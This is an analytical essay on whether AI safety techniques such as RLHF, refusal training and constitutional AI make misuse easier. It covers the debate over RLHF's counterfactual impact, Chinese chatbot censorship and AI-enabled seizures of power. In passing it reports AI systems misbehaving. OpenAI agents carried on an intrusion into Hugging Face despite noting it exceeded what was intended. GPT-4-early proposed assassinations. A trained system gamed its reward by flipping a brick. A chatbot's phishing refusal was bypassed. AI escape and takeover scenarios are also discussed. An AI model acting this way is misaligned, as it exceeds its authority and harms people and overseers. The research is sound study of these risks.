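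4. It explains why misusers had no adequate substitute. The argument fails if the chatbot only told them what they would have found in a library. The opposite mistake is to assume that any similar model would have done. Williams and colleagues point out that this is true only if misusers know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. A terrorist might well choose the most famous model over the least protected one.
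5. It subtracts the misuse that the technique prevents. Suppose malicious developers use a technique to commit two extra crimes a year, while the same technique stops five crimes by ordinary users. An argument that counts only the two extra crimes will find facilitation where the total has fallen by three. The net figure need not be exact if there are good reasons to think that one side is much larger.
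6. It gets from ordinary misuse to catastrophic misuse. Better scam emails are not evidence of a higher risk of pandemics. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conceded in 2025 that the models of the time might not give many people access to biological weapons, because most lacked the laboratory skills and equipment. They reach catastrophe through their definition of AGI, which would be at least as capable as the expert groups that can already build such weapons. That step does not work for a claim about models now on sale, which needs evidence of its own.

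A claim about fraud or other ordinary misuse can do without the sixth part.

### One safeguard, a technique and the research behind it

Claims of facilitation also differ in scope, so they need different baselines. If a critic says that refusal training made a particular chatbot more dangerous, the baseline is the same chatbot without that training. If the claim is that the general use of RLHF makes misuse more likely, the baseline is an industry that trains its models in some other way. If a critic blames the research that produced RLHF, the baseline is usually a world in which someone else makes the same discovery later.

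Some of the three claims can be true while others are false. Refusal training could reduce misuse of every model that has it, and the research behind it could still have increased misuse by helping to turn an awkward text predictor into a product for millions of people. Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support another. For example, a trial of one chatbot with and without its filter cannot show what the industry would have done if nobody had developed RLHF.

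Claims about research depend heavily on replaceability, the degree to which other people or other methods would have produced the same result. The most detailed public argument about the replaceability of a safety technique concerns RLHF.

### Whether RLHF would have come anyway

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Some people concerned with AI safety had argued that RLHF made AI systems more useful and profitable and so brought dangerous abilities closer. Christiano answered that developers had good substitutes. Imitation learning, in which a model learns to copy examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and cruder fixes could deal with many obvious problems. He also argued that the more commercially important RLHF became, the more certain it was that someone would develop it. In a footnote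 added much later, he guessed "wildly" that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

His main critic in the replies, whom the footnote calls Oliver, argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which had just become a huge success. He compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. He also asked why, if other companies had been bound to develop the method, none had set it up in the meantime except Anthropic, which he discounted because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

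Christiano thought ChatGPT had succeeded for other reasons. It was easy to use, OpenAI had trained it for conversation, and the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have found out before long anyway, probably when GPT-4 appeared. He suggested asking how much investment ChatGPT had brought forward, and by how long, instead of treating the whole sum as new money.

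Their estimates then moved closer together. Oliver put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano said he would probably accept that. He guessed that AGI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later without the release of ChatGPT, while Oliver guessed closer to 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into AGI than most AI investment does. Both guesses cover ChatGPT's whole effect, so the share due to RLHF would be smaller.

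Microsoft soon provided a possible test of the substitutes by releasing Sydney, a chatbot that became notorious for its aggressive responses. Oliver cited a guess that Microsoft had trained Sydney by imitation, without RLHF, and took the result as a sign that imitation could not produce a product worth selling. Another reply suggested that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly, since it repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

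Two OpenAI models allowed a closer comparison, because the company had trained one to imitate highly rated answers and the other with RLHF. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, but other commenters noted that the models might also have had different training data. One suggested that the methods differ little in how well they produce good answers but more in how well they prevent bad ones. If so, comparisons of average quality would miss the main reason a cautious company might insist on RLHF.

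Christiano also argued that without RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly once they saw their mistake. He expected this surge in investment to cancel most of the benefit of delaying progress. A critic who imagines history without RLHF but with everything else unchanged has not answered this argument.

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work had made no difference if other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and had done harm if they would not have. Christiano replied on LessWrong that doing something sooner or in a different way matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits.

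The invented figures show how much timing matters. A safeguarded model leads to 1.5 more crimes a year than a raw one. If a research team made such models possible and nobody else would ever have done so, its work adds 1.5 crimes every year. If another team would have done the same six months later, the first team's work adds 0.75 crimes in total. The benefits of the research shrink for the same reason, so Christiano's case for them also depends on timing. He thought that an early start on RLHF would let researchers reach the harder problems sooner.

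Several people's counterfactual contributions need not add up to their combined effect. Christiano complained that if every event in the history of AI received as much credit as Oliver gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the investment to be explained. A commenter replied that such a sum is not always a mistake. If two people start a company together and neither would have done it alone, each is responsible for the whole company on a counterfactual test, so their contributions add up to twice the actual total. But in the asbestos case, each mine owner's contribution is zero. So we can infer little about the effect of the whole field's work on RLHF from a finding that one team's research had little effect.

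Schmied (2026) reports in *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* that people now also raise the same worry about interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and tests of what models can do.

But Christiano and Oliver were arguing about the speed of AI progress, not the amount of misuse. Even if Oliver is right about the 16 weeks, it would take a further argument to show that the same models cause more harm if they arrive earlier. One such argument is that defenders would have less time to prepare. That could matter a great deal if they were 16 weeks from finishing a vaccine or repairing a widespread software flaw, but much less if they had not yet started.

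## The argument that obedient models are easier to misuse

Christiano and Oliver disagreed about how far RLHF had sped up AI progress. Another argument links such methods to misuse directly, whatever their effect on speed. It concerns alignment techniques, the methods that make an AI system do what its developer or user wants, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can't carry out a harmful plan with an AI system that they can't steer.
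2. Alignment techniques make AI systems steerable.
3. Training a system to refuse harmful requests stops only some of the people who would misuse it.
4. Therefore, alignment techniques make catastrophic misuse more likely.

Each premise is plausible, but the conclusion follows only if steerability adds more misuse than refusal training prevents and the systems would otherwise have lacked that steerability.

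### Friederich's argument from the meaning of alignment

The philosopher Simon Friederich made this argument about AGI in 2023. By alignment he meant intent alignment, in which an AI system tries to do what its operators want. Such a system would obey a dictator as readily as anyone else. Because an AGI would be more able than any person at almost everything, it could give its operators more power than any existing weapon or surveillance system does. Friederich expected someone to abuse this power eventually, even if the first operators were benevolent, because people's intentions change and new operators take over. He thought legal limits on the AGI's use would be fragile because the AGI would still obey a leader who ignored them, like a police force that put the leader's wishes above the law.

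An AGI that obeys nobody could be just as dangerous. Power helps with almost any goal, so an AGI with goals of its own might take control from people to achieve them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the choice between these two dangers the AGI alignment dilemma. Friederich thought the danger from a disobedient AGI would be greatest when AGI was new and would fall once developers learned to align it, while the danger from an obedient AGI would last as long as the AGI did. He tentatively proposed an AGI that works like a public institution, such as a university or a constitutional court, and resists capture by any individual.

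### Yum's argument from easy alignment

In *Language Agents and Malevolent Design*, Yum (2024) applied similar reasoning to language agents, a technology closer to the present. A language agent repeatedly calls a language model to plan and act, and it stores its goals and plans as ordinary sentences that people can read. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had proposed building AI systems this way.

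The proposal was meant to avoid a common problem with training by reward. In an experiment Yum describes, researchers wanted an AI system to stack a red brick on a blue one, and rewarded it for raising the underside of the red brick. The system turned the red brick upside down instead. A language agent takes its instructions in words, so nobody has to turn the goal into a numerical reward that the system can earn without achieving the goal.

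Yum accepts that language agents would be easier to align, but argues that if a method makes it easier to give AI systems goals in general, it also makes it easier to give them harmful ones. More people would then build harmful systems, because armies, repressive governments and criminals already have reasons to want them. Yum expects the biggest change among people who can't program. Being able to read an agent's plans could also tempt a powerful organisation that wanted a biological weapon but had held back for fear that its AI would make a mistake. Some people might even try to misuse AI because they wrongly believed that alignment had become easy.

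Yum also argues that language agents would probably do more harm than good. Some of the possible harms, such as human extinction, are irreversible. Unlike the makers of medical software, criminals don't wait for regulators' approval, and it is usually easier to cause damage than to sustain a benefit.

Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replies that many of the harms on Yum's list, such as mass surveillance, depend on progress in computer vision and ordinary language models, which would continue whether or not anyone solved the alignment problem. The list also omits the main harm that alignment is supposed to prevent, a catastrophe caused by an AI system that people can't control. Yum suggests that misaligned systems are often harmless, citing a translation program that garbled a name. Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear misalignment are thinking of far more capable systems.

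These objections are weaker against the claim that language agents facilitate misuse. A lower risk of losing control of AI is a good reason to use an alignment technique, but it does not reduce misuse. Yum could therefore be right about facilitation but wrong that language agents do more harm than good. The missing baseline weakens both claims. Yum gives reasons to expect more misuse as AI improves, but no way to tell how much of the increase would come from easier alignment.

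### What the definition of alignment leaves open

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply to Friederich that an AGI could be aligned with everyone whose interests count. Their reply depends on the alignment target, their term for the group whose goals the system shares. The danger Friederich describes arises when the target is a small group that can use the system against everybody else.

Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Friederich called his institution-like AGI unaligned but acknowledged that it might count as aligned under a broader definition.

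It may also be impossible to build a system aligned with everyone. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that human values vary, conflict and change over time, and that AI systems may themselves change them. These values therefore don't provide a single fixed target. Some researchers would replace that target with principles chosen through a fair process, which Großmann finds more plausible, but people would still have to agree on what makes a process fair. Alignment with everyone is therefore a poor basis for reassurance, but the argument from definition still fails if such a system is possible even in principle.

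Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that alignment comes in degrees. A partly aligned AGI might share human goals closely enough not to seize power, but not closely enough to carry out a dictator's plans reliably. It could also pose both dangers, if it obeyed well enough to carry out one catastrophic attack but was still likely to escape control.

Current AI systems can be capable enough to take part in a serious attack without reliably doing what their developers want. Großmann cites METR, an independent evaluator, which investigated OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. Some of the agents noted that the attack went beyond what OpenAI intended but carried on anyway.

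Alignment can also be static or dynamic. A system is statically aligned with someone if its goals match that person's current goals, even if the person later changes their mind. It is dynamically aligned if its goals change along with the person's. Suppose a general installs an AGI in January that shares his aim of restoring order in the capital, and in March he decides to cancel the elections. A dynamically aligned AGI would help him, while a statically aligned one would keep to the January aim and might work against him.

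Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect dynamic alignment to allow more misuse, and more sophisticated misuse, because long plans usually need revising. But static alignment gives only partial protection, since the general might have wanted to cancel the elections from the start. And once the AGI's goals no longer match anyone's, it is misaligned, with all the dangers of losing control.

The argument leaves open whether present techniques produce dynamic or static alignment. Training a model to follow instructions looks dynamic, since its behavior changes with the instructions. Training it on a fixed set of human ratings looks static. A safeguarded chatbot seems to combine the two, because it does whatever task the user sets but keeps the same limits for everyone. If so, a developer doesn't have to choose between an obedient model and a stubborn one, and the risk of misuse depends on how well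 the fixed limits hold.

### How alignment techniques could help misusers

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that catastrophic misuse of an AI system would be extremely hard, and perhaps often impossible, without alignment techniques, because these techniques make its behaviour predictable and useful. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more likely to give a user dangerous information, and to give it accurately. Harmlessness training works against this, but they think a system with too little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous even if nobody had taught it to refuse.

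Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also examine representation engineering, which directly changes the activity inside a model. It can make a model more or less honest, and more or less inclined to seek power. An ordinary chatbot user can't do this. Malicious developers and governments could use all these techniques for their own ends, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung regard this as the most straightforward route to misuse.

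Safety researchers often want an AI system to be corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it, for example by changing its goals. This protects against an AGI that has learned the wrong goals and would otherwise defend them. But someone who can correct a system can also repurpose it, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung count corrigibility among the properties that could make misuse easier. The size of this effect depends on whose corrections the system accepts. If only the developer can change its goals, ordinary users can't exploit its corrigibility, though someone who stole the weights could.

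An AGI might instead resist misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect it would usually succeed if resisting misuse were a stable goal and it were more capable than any person. They are less confident that developers would produce such a system. Training might make the AGI resist only some kinds of misuse, or leave a hidden weakness that an attacker could find, and customers may not want an assistant that opposes their instructions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung worry most about an AGI that is obedient enough to carry out complicated plans but resists misuse inconsistently.

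Researchers usually regard an AI system's tendency to preserve its own goals as a danger, because it makes the system hard to correct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the same tendency would make the system harder for a misuser to redirect. Similarly, less independent systems pose less risk of escaping control but can't deliberately resist a misuser. This reasoning applies to AGI, but they also thought the AI agents of 2025 were especially easy to misuse, because agents gave attackers more points of entry than chatbots did.

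Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think robustness research might make models safer without making them easier to misuse. It aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when inputs are unfamiliar or deliberately misleading. If it succeeded, users could no longer talk a model out of its refusals, and unlike RLHF, it doesn't give anyone a new way to choose what the model does. They therefore see no direct path from robustness research to catastrophic misuse. But they note that it could do harm indirectly, because people might be unable to redirect a perfectly robust system whose goals were bad from the start.

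The case for robustness is strongest where the developer means well. A government that used AI to watch its citizens would also want a system those citizens couldn't mislead. So robustness probably reduces misuse by ordinary users, but it could increase or reduce misuse by developers.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it likely that some influential alignment techniques, to the extent that they work, increase the chance of catastrophic misuse of AGI, but they call the matter "necessarily speculative". They examined only a few techniques and don't estimate the size of the increase. They don't recommend giving up on alignment, since a technique that increased misuse might still be worth using if it reduced the risk of losing control by more. They suggest that the same trade-off may exist for current AI, with less at stake on both sides.

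### Steering a model that nobody has aligned

Researchers can test the argument's premises on current models, but only for misuse well short of using AGI to seize power. The claim that people can't steer an unaligned system is too strong for base language models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* that people without specialised knowledge could get these models to carry out malicious instructions, and that the results could be as risky as those from models trained for malicious purposes.

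Raw models are less reliable than models trained with RLHF. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers compared the raw model GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version trained with RLHF. GPT-3 answered one question about a piece of code only about half the time, while InstructGPT handled such questions more reliably and needed less careful wording. The researchers found that RLHF did more to make a model helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in its size.

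This difference in reliability matters most for long plans. Suppose a plan has ten steps and fails if the model gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete about one plan in 1,000 (0.5¹⁰). A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete about 60 per cent (0.95¹⁰), even though it is less than twice as likely to get any single step right.

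People who can recognise a wrong answer can ask again. With a model that is right half the time, they would need two attempts per step on average, or about 20 for a ten-step plan. Experts are more likely than novices to notice mistakes, but they also need the model less. Instruction training therefore probably makes the most difference to people who want to do something complicated and can't check the answers themselves.

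Someone with the weights of a raw model can also train it to follow instructions. Training the largest version of InstructGPT took less than 2 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Withholding instruction training from a published model therefore achieves little, because other people can soon add it themselves. Published research on alignment techniques helps them do so.

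### Obedience before refusal in the early GPT-4

There is better evidence that alignment techniques make models more useful to people who want to misuse them. OpenAI's researchers wrote in the InstructGPT paper that making models better at following users' intentions "also makes them easier to misuse". When they told InstructGPT to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. They had not yet trained it to refuse harmful requests and planned to explore that later.

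*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how OpenAI first used RLHF to make GPT-4 as helpful as possible, and only afterwards to make it more harmless. The paper calls the version between these two rounds GPT-4-early. Labenz, an outside tester, reported that this version did its best to satisfy any request, however terrible. When he posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named them.

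Guest and colleagues point out that releasing GPT-4-early would have increased the risk of misuse, although it was in some sense more aligned than the public version of GPT-4. They stress that nobody has suggested OpenAI meant to release it. The example doesn't show whether the finished GPT-4 led to more misuse than a raw GPT-4 would have.

The word "steerable" doesn't specify who does the steering. Guest and colleagues define alignment as acting in the way the developer intended. On that definition, better alignment makes a model more likely to refuse a user who wants a biological weapon, provided the developer doesn't want to help such people. GPT-4-early was closely aligned with its users, and the finished model was closer to what OpenAI wanted. Friederich spoke of an AGI's "operators", which could mean developers or users. The argument about obedience is strongest when the misuser is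 the person whose wishes the model is trained to follow.

### How much refusal training has to prevent

For misuse by ordinary users, the outcome depends on whether refusals take away more than obedience adds. Let *r* be the expected misuse with a raw model and *h* the expected misuse with a helpful-only one. Refusal training and filters bring misuse back down to the raw model's level if they prevent a share of it equal to

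1 − *r*/*h*

In the earlier invented example, a raw model led to 1.5 successful crimes a year and a helpful-only model led to 4. The safeguards would have had to prevent 62.5 per cent of those 4 crimes to bring the number back down to 1.5, but they prevented only 25 per cent.

The share of attacks that safeguards must prevent may be much higher for catastrophic misuse. Suppose the yearly chance of an attack with mass casualties is 0.01 per cent with a raw model, which is of little help with such a complicated task, and 1 per cent with a helpful-only model. Safeguards would then have to prevent 99 per cent of these attacks to bring the risk back to the raw model's level. Catastrophic misuse is therefore the strongest case for Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's view, because refusals can fail less often when a plan depends more on a reliable assistant.

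Nobody knows the true values of *r* and *h*, but *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) gives some idea of how refusals work. It scored open-weight models on questions about dangerous biology by multiplying each model's compliance rate by its accuracy. A model with 5 per cent compliance and 60 per cent accuracy would score 0.03. Most of the safeguarded models scored below 0.05. With the safeguards removed, the models complied far more often and were about as accurate as before. The gap between the two versions grew with model size.

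These results suggest that refusals can block most direct requests even though the model keeps the knowledge needed to answer them. They don't measure what happens when a determined user keeps trying, so the low scores probably overstate the protection. They also compare models with and without safeguards, which tests only the safeguards. To find out whether training as a whole facilitates misuse, researchers would have to include raw models and measure what people could achieve with each kind of model.

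Removing safeguards can also damage a model. One method lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, although the loss was smaller in larger models and another method caused hardly any. Helpful-only models also may not be perfectly obedient. The AI researcher Owain Evans told 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on AI risk, that some of Anthropic's helpful-only models were misaligned to some degree. If such models sometimes depart from what users want, they are a slightly unreliable stand-in for the fully obedient system in the argument.

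The claim that refusal training stops only some misusers is well supported. Yum's evidence came from early chatbots and included a journalist's 2023 report that ChatGPT had refused to write a phishing email but wrote one soon afterwards. Safeguards have improved a great deal since then, but there are theoretical reasons to expect gaps. Großmann cites a 2026 proof that, for some language models, there could be harmful prompts that no efficient filter can distinguish from harmless ones. The proof concerns specially constructed models, so it doesn't show that a good filter must fail often in practice.

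### Whether developers would have built obedient models anyway

Whether instruction-following is a safety technique depends on what people mean by alignment. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes several aims that go by that name. One is task reliability, which means getting a system to do competently what its developers want. Another is making sure that AI doesn't worsen undesirable trends in society, for example by helping powerful people manipulate others. A third is preventing AI systems from taking over. A system can do well on task reliability and badly on the other two, and the paper puts InstructGPT under task reliability.

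Instruction training still counts as a safety technique if the term covers any method meant to make a system behave as intended. OpenAI presented InstructGPT as alignment research and hoped to use RLHF in methods for controlling much more capable systems. But it also trained the model on requests from its customers, and the training improved its product. If the training's main purpose was commercial, the argument is more a criticism of building useful AI than of safety research.

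Most of the qualities that make a model easy to misuse also make it easy to sell. Guest and colleagues observe that AI companies already have strong incentives to make their systems more useful, because users pay for systems that do what they ask. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a similar point and add that companies may prioritize usefulness to customers over preventing misuse. Both observations support Christiano's view that companies would have found a way to make models obedient without his work on RLHF.

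A company loses some customers' goodwill whenever its model refuses a request, and much of the harm from misuse falls on people who are not its customers. Lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity give companies reasons to prevent misuse, but Guest and colleagues expect them to underinvest in reducing large-scale risks compared with making models useful. The researchers therefore advise governments and charities to fund alignment work that reduces risk more than it adds to usefulness, since companies would probably do the rest anyway.

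If they are right, the argument about obedience applies much more to some safety work than to the rest. It is most convincing as an explanation of why useful AI is dangerous and why a company that trains a model to obey needs very reliable safeguards. It gives some reason to worry about new steering methods that companies would not soon have found themselves. It gives almost no reason to do less refusal training, because that training makes a model less obedient to users who would misuse it.

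## Safety methods used by malicious developers and governments

Refusal training makes a model less obedient to its users, but not to the company that trains it. If that company has harmful aims, or takes orders from a government that does, a safety method can work as its inventors intended and still contribute to misuse. This is the problem of a bad principal, where "principal" is the economists' term for the person or organisation an agent acts for.

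Bai and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2022, in the paper that introduced constitutional AI. They wrote that methods which help developers get the behaviour they intend "also make it easier to train pernicious systems". One reason is that someone who wants a model to flatter a ruler can rewrite a short list of principles, which costs less than hiring and briefing new raters. The researchers also thought the method's first stage might be particularly accessible because it doesn't use reinforcement learning, which is hard to run on a large model. They expected that developers could use the same procedure to change a model's tone, personality or answers to a whole category of questions.

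"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" warns that developers who need fewer human raters could release systems that few people have observed. This could help a malicious developer, because raters who score a model's answers to political questions can object to their instructions or tell a journalist about them.

### Censorship and manipulation as misuse

Ball and Hackemann, a machine-learning researcher and a political scientist at LMU Munich, have since generalized this point in *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026). They argue that alignment methods serve whatever purpose their owner chooses, and that governments and companies already use them for censorship and manipulation. The paper won an award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, according to LMU's *The other side of AI safety* (2026).

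Ball and Hackemann define censorship as making information unavailable to users, and manipulation as distorting facts or slanting answers to influence people, often without their knowledge. They do not count all censorship or manipulation as misuse, because every alignment method suppresses or changes some output and societies disagree about the limits of free speech. They call either one misuse only when it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information, or when it serves the private interests of a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see the decisions nor challenge them.

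The private-interest test is so loose that a shopping assistant might meet it by quietly favouring its maker's products, though few people would call that serious harm. But a state that uses chatbots to hide a massacre from its citizens is misusing them by any reasonable definition.

### Access, cost and skill

Ball and Hackemann compare three points at which someone can control a model: when filtering the data before training, during later training such as RLHF or constitutional AI, and while the model runs. Run-time controls include filters and the system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that precedes each conversation.

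| | Data filtering | Later training | Run-time control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Pre-training process | Model weights | Running service |
| Computing power | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Technical skill | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of modification | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of the effect | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

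The controls that are easiest to apply also change a model the least. A company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but the model keeps its knowledge and most of its tendencies. Ball and Hackemann give the example of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Musk announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, and Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because of changes to its system prompt. An instruction to be more "politically incorrect" also led Grok to praise Hitler.

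The table understates how much run-time control depends on earlier training. A raw model would often ignore a system prompt, so anyone who uses one relies on alignment research and the expensive training that taught the model to follow instructions.

Governments mostly act through companies, which they can compel by law. Ball and Hackemann cite reports that the governments of Vietnam, Thailand, Russia, Belarus and Iran, among others, have intervened in AI models or tried to develop their own to suit a political agenda. They also cite the Trump administration's pressure on American companies to remove instructions about diversity, but their most detailed evidence comes from China.

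### What China's regulator requires

Ball and Hackemann report that China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are "safe". They must also supply 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) shows that these figures come from a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, which cites "people familiar with the matter" for the number of test questions.

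The published rules confirm the practice but set much lower numbers. In February 2024, the national standards committee TC260 issued guidance for developers, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which recommends at least 2,000 test questions and requires at least 500 that the model should refuse. The reported figures are 10 to 35 times as high for test questions and 10 to 20 times as high for refusals.

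Part of the gap probably reflects how officials apply the rules. Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* cites a report by NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance help, that provincial regulators often demand more than the written minimum. NetEase recommends 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, which is at most half the lowest figure in the *Journal*. The largest numbers therefore still rest on anonymous sources, although the requirement itself does not.

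TC260's document covers all the methods in Ball and Hackemann's table:

- Before training, developers must reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", and filter the rest with keywords, classifiers and human checks.
- When monitoring turns up a problem, they must correct the model through further training, including reinforcement learning.
- While the service runs, they must check what users type, and take measures such as suspending service to anyone who enters forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day.

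The guidance forbids material involving terrorism, pornography and ethnic hatred, as well as material that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or harms the image of the state. It also tells developers to pay attention to the risk that people will use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, but sets no test for it, while recommending at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks to "socialist core values". Bit Wise found that a draft national standard of May 2024 dropped the reference to weapons, and concluded that political censorship was the standard's bottom line.

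A model can also fail by refusing too many questions. Developers must test it on at least 300 questions from the bank of those it should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95 per cent of them. They must also test it on at least 300 from a bank of questions it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and national heroes, and it may refuse no more than 5 per cent of these.

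The *Financial Times*, quoted at length in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, described one such audit, for which officials visited a company in Hangzhou. The company failed the first time and was given no clear explanation. It asked its competitors for advice and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months. Most Chinese chatbots rejected questions about the killings around Tiananmen Square on 4 June 1989. Baidu's Ernie told users to try a different question, and some companies blocked every question about President Xi Jinping.

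### Whether cruder tools would have done as well

China has used safety methods to censor chatbots. This counts as facilitation only if the methods led to more harmful censorship than there would have been without them, and Ball and Hackemann's evidence does not include that comparison.

Much of the censorship would have happened anyway. China began blocking foreign websites two decades before it began auditing chatbots, and keyword lists are older than language models. Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024) points out that Chinese chatbots avoid the same subjects as Chinese search engines and social media. Ball and Hackemann themselves raise the objection that a government can simply ban the models it dislikes, as China has done with Western ones.

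In one of the examples, Western models also avoid some sensitive subjects when people write to them in simplified Chinese, because censors had already shaped much of the Chinese text that the models learned from. This ordinary internet censorship would have had the same effect if nobody had invented RLHF or any other alignment method.

The chatbots still seem to be censored partly with crude tools. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders tested three of them for *Controlling information in the age of AI*. It received almost identical replies on human rights and China's political system however it phrased the question, and some answers disappeared as they were being written. Asked twice why the journalist Zhang Zhan was in prison, DeepSeek gave two nearly identical answers praising China's independent judiciary and never mentioned her name. Fixed scripts and output filters could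 explain much of this, though training can also produce stock answers.

The rule against excessive refusals is harder to satisfy with tools such as keyword filters. A filter can block every question containing Xi's name, but it can't write an acceptable essay on the history of the Communist Party. Developers can train a model to write one, and to adapt the official view to whatever a user asks. Unlike a refusal, a fluent, slanted answer doesn't show users that there is something they aren't allowed to read, so alignment methods probably add more to manipulation than to censorship.

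The size of the increase depends on what the government would have done without these methods. If it had banned chatbots, its citizens would have learned no more about Tiananmen Square, because search results are censored too, but they would not have been exposed to a persuasive new source of official opinion. If it had allowed chatbots with keyword filters, citizens would have received more refusals, but probably also more true answers that the filters failed to block. The difference would be greatest compared with uncensored chatbots, which the government is very unlikely to have permitted.

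AI can also reduce the cost of censorship. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI powered censorship system* (2025) describes a shift from labour-intensive censorship to AI. A government that needs fewer people to censor can examine more text, so even one that already censors thoroughly may censor more. But some of the saving comes from using AI to read other people's writing, which any good classifier can do, rather than from controlling what a chatbot writes.

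Alignment methods have therefore probably facilitated the manipulation of chatbot users, while their effect on the total amount of censorship is much less certain.

### From censorship to a seizure of power

Censorship could help a leader take more power or make existing power permanent. It is not catastrophic misuse, because it does not by itself kill large numbers of people, and a government that censors its citizens usually holds power already.

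*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which examines how AI could undermine civilian control of the state's forces, cites research showing that democracies now decline more often through elected leaders gradually expanding their own powers than through coups. The same research also shows that digital surveillance and control of information make it easier for leaders in office to suppress opposition. A president who could slant the answers of a country's main chatbots would have one more way to do this, alongside friendly newspapers and television stations.

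Qureshi reports a related view from Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI. Hadshar thinks a small elite could gain extreme power without a coup or a dramatic end to democracy. Elections, courts and the threat of strikes would formally remain but lose their force, because the elite could use vast numbers of AI workers to get around them.

Aligned AI systems can help someone seize power more directly by replacing people than by censoring them. Rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out badly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a dictator would no longer need these people if AI systems aligned with the dictator's commands could perform the key functions of the state. Automated armed forces could also make military coups more likely.

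Obedient AI could replace the people a government needs to carry out its orders, which no cruder tool could do. Censorship depends less on new technology, since a government without RLHF can still ban books and block websites. The argument that misuse depends on safety techniques is therefore stronger for seizures of power than for censorship, although the evidence is weaker because nobody has yet taken over a country using obedient AI. Would-be dictators would also have their own reasons to pay for obedient AI even if safety researchers had never worked on it.

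The argument also depends on the developer's alignment method. An AI police force trained to refuse unlawful orders could preserve some of the protection that a conscientious officer provides now, but only as long as the ruler could not retrain or replace the system. Unless the ruler controls the company that sells the AI, they may also become dependent on that company, which could keep its own limits in place. According to *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, AI increases a state's capacity while making its leaders rely on agents and providers.

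Some routes to a coup depend more on a model's abilities than on any safety method. The forum post *Mythos and AI enabled coups* discusses Forethought's concern that plotters with strong enough hacking abilities could disable or take over autonomous weapons during a constitutional crisis. It argues that Anthropic's Mythos has made this more feasible. An obedient model would help the plotters, but whether its developer had trained a chatbot to avoid politics would make little difference to the danger.

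The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* describes how surveillance, persuasion and the economic advantages of central control could reinforce one another and make a totalitarian government more stable than any in the past. The paper adds that attempts to prevent misaligned AI could inadvertently create tools for surveillance and control. For instance, a system built to watch for dangerous uses of AI would also be useful for finding dissidents.

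### Audits, rival models and further research

Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They cite reports linking poorly aligned chatbots to suicides. They also warn that models without safeguards could help criminals and terrorists, and that misaligned systems could do more damage as they act with less supervision. Stopping the research would also do little about the censorship they describe, because the governments concerned already have the published methods. It might keep future improvements from those governments, which would matter more if West and Aydin are right that better-aligned models may be easier to turn to opposite values.

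Ball and Hackemann propose that developers disclose their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. Since a hostile state won't cooperate, they also want standard tests that outsiders can run on any chatbot to see what it suppresses and how it is biased. Existing tests mostly cover a single country, a narrow set of subjects or the divide between left and right.

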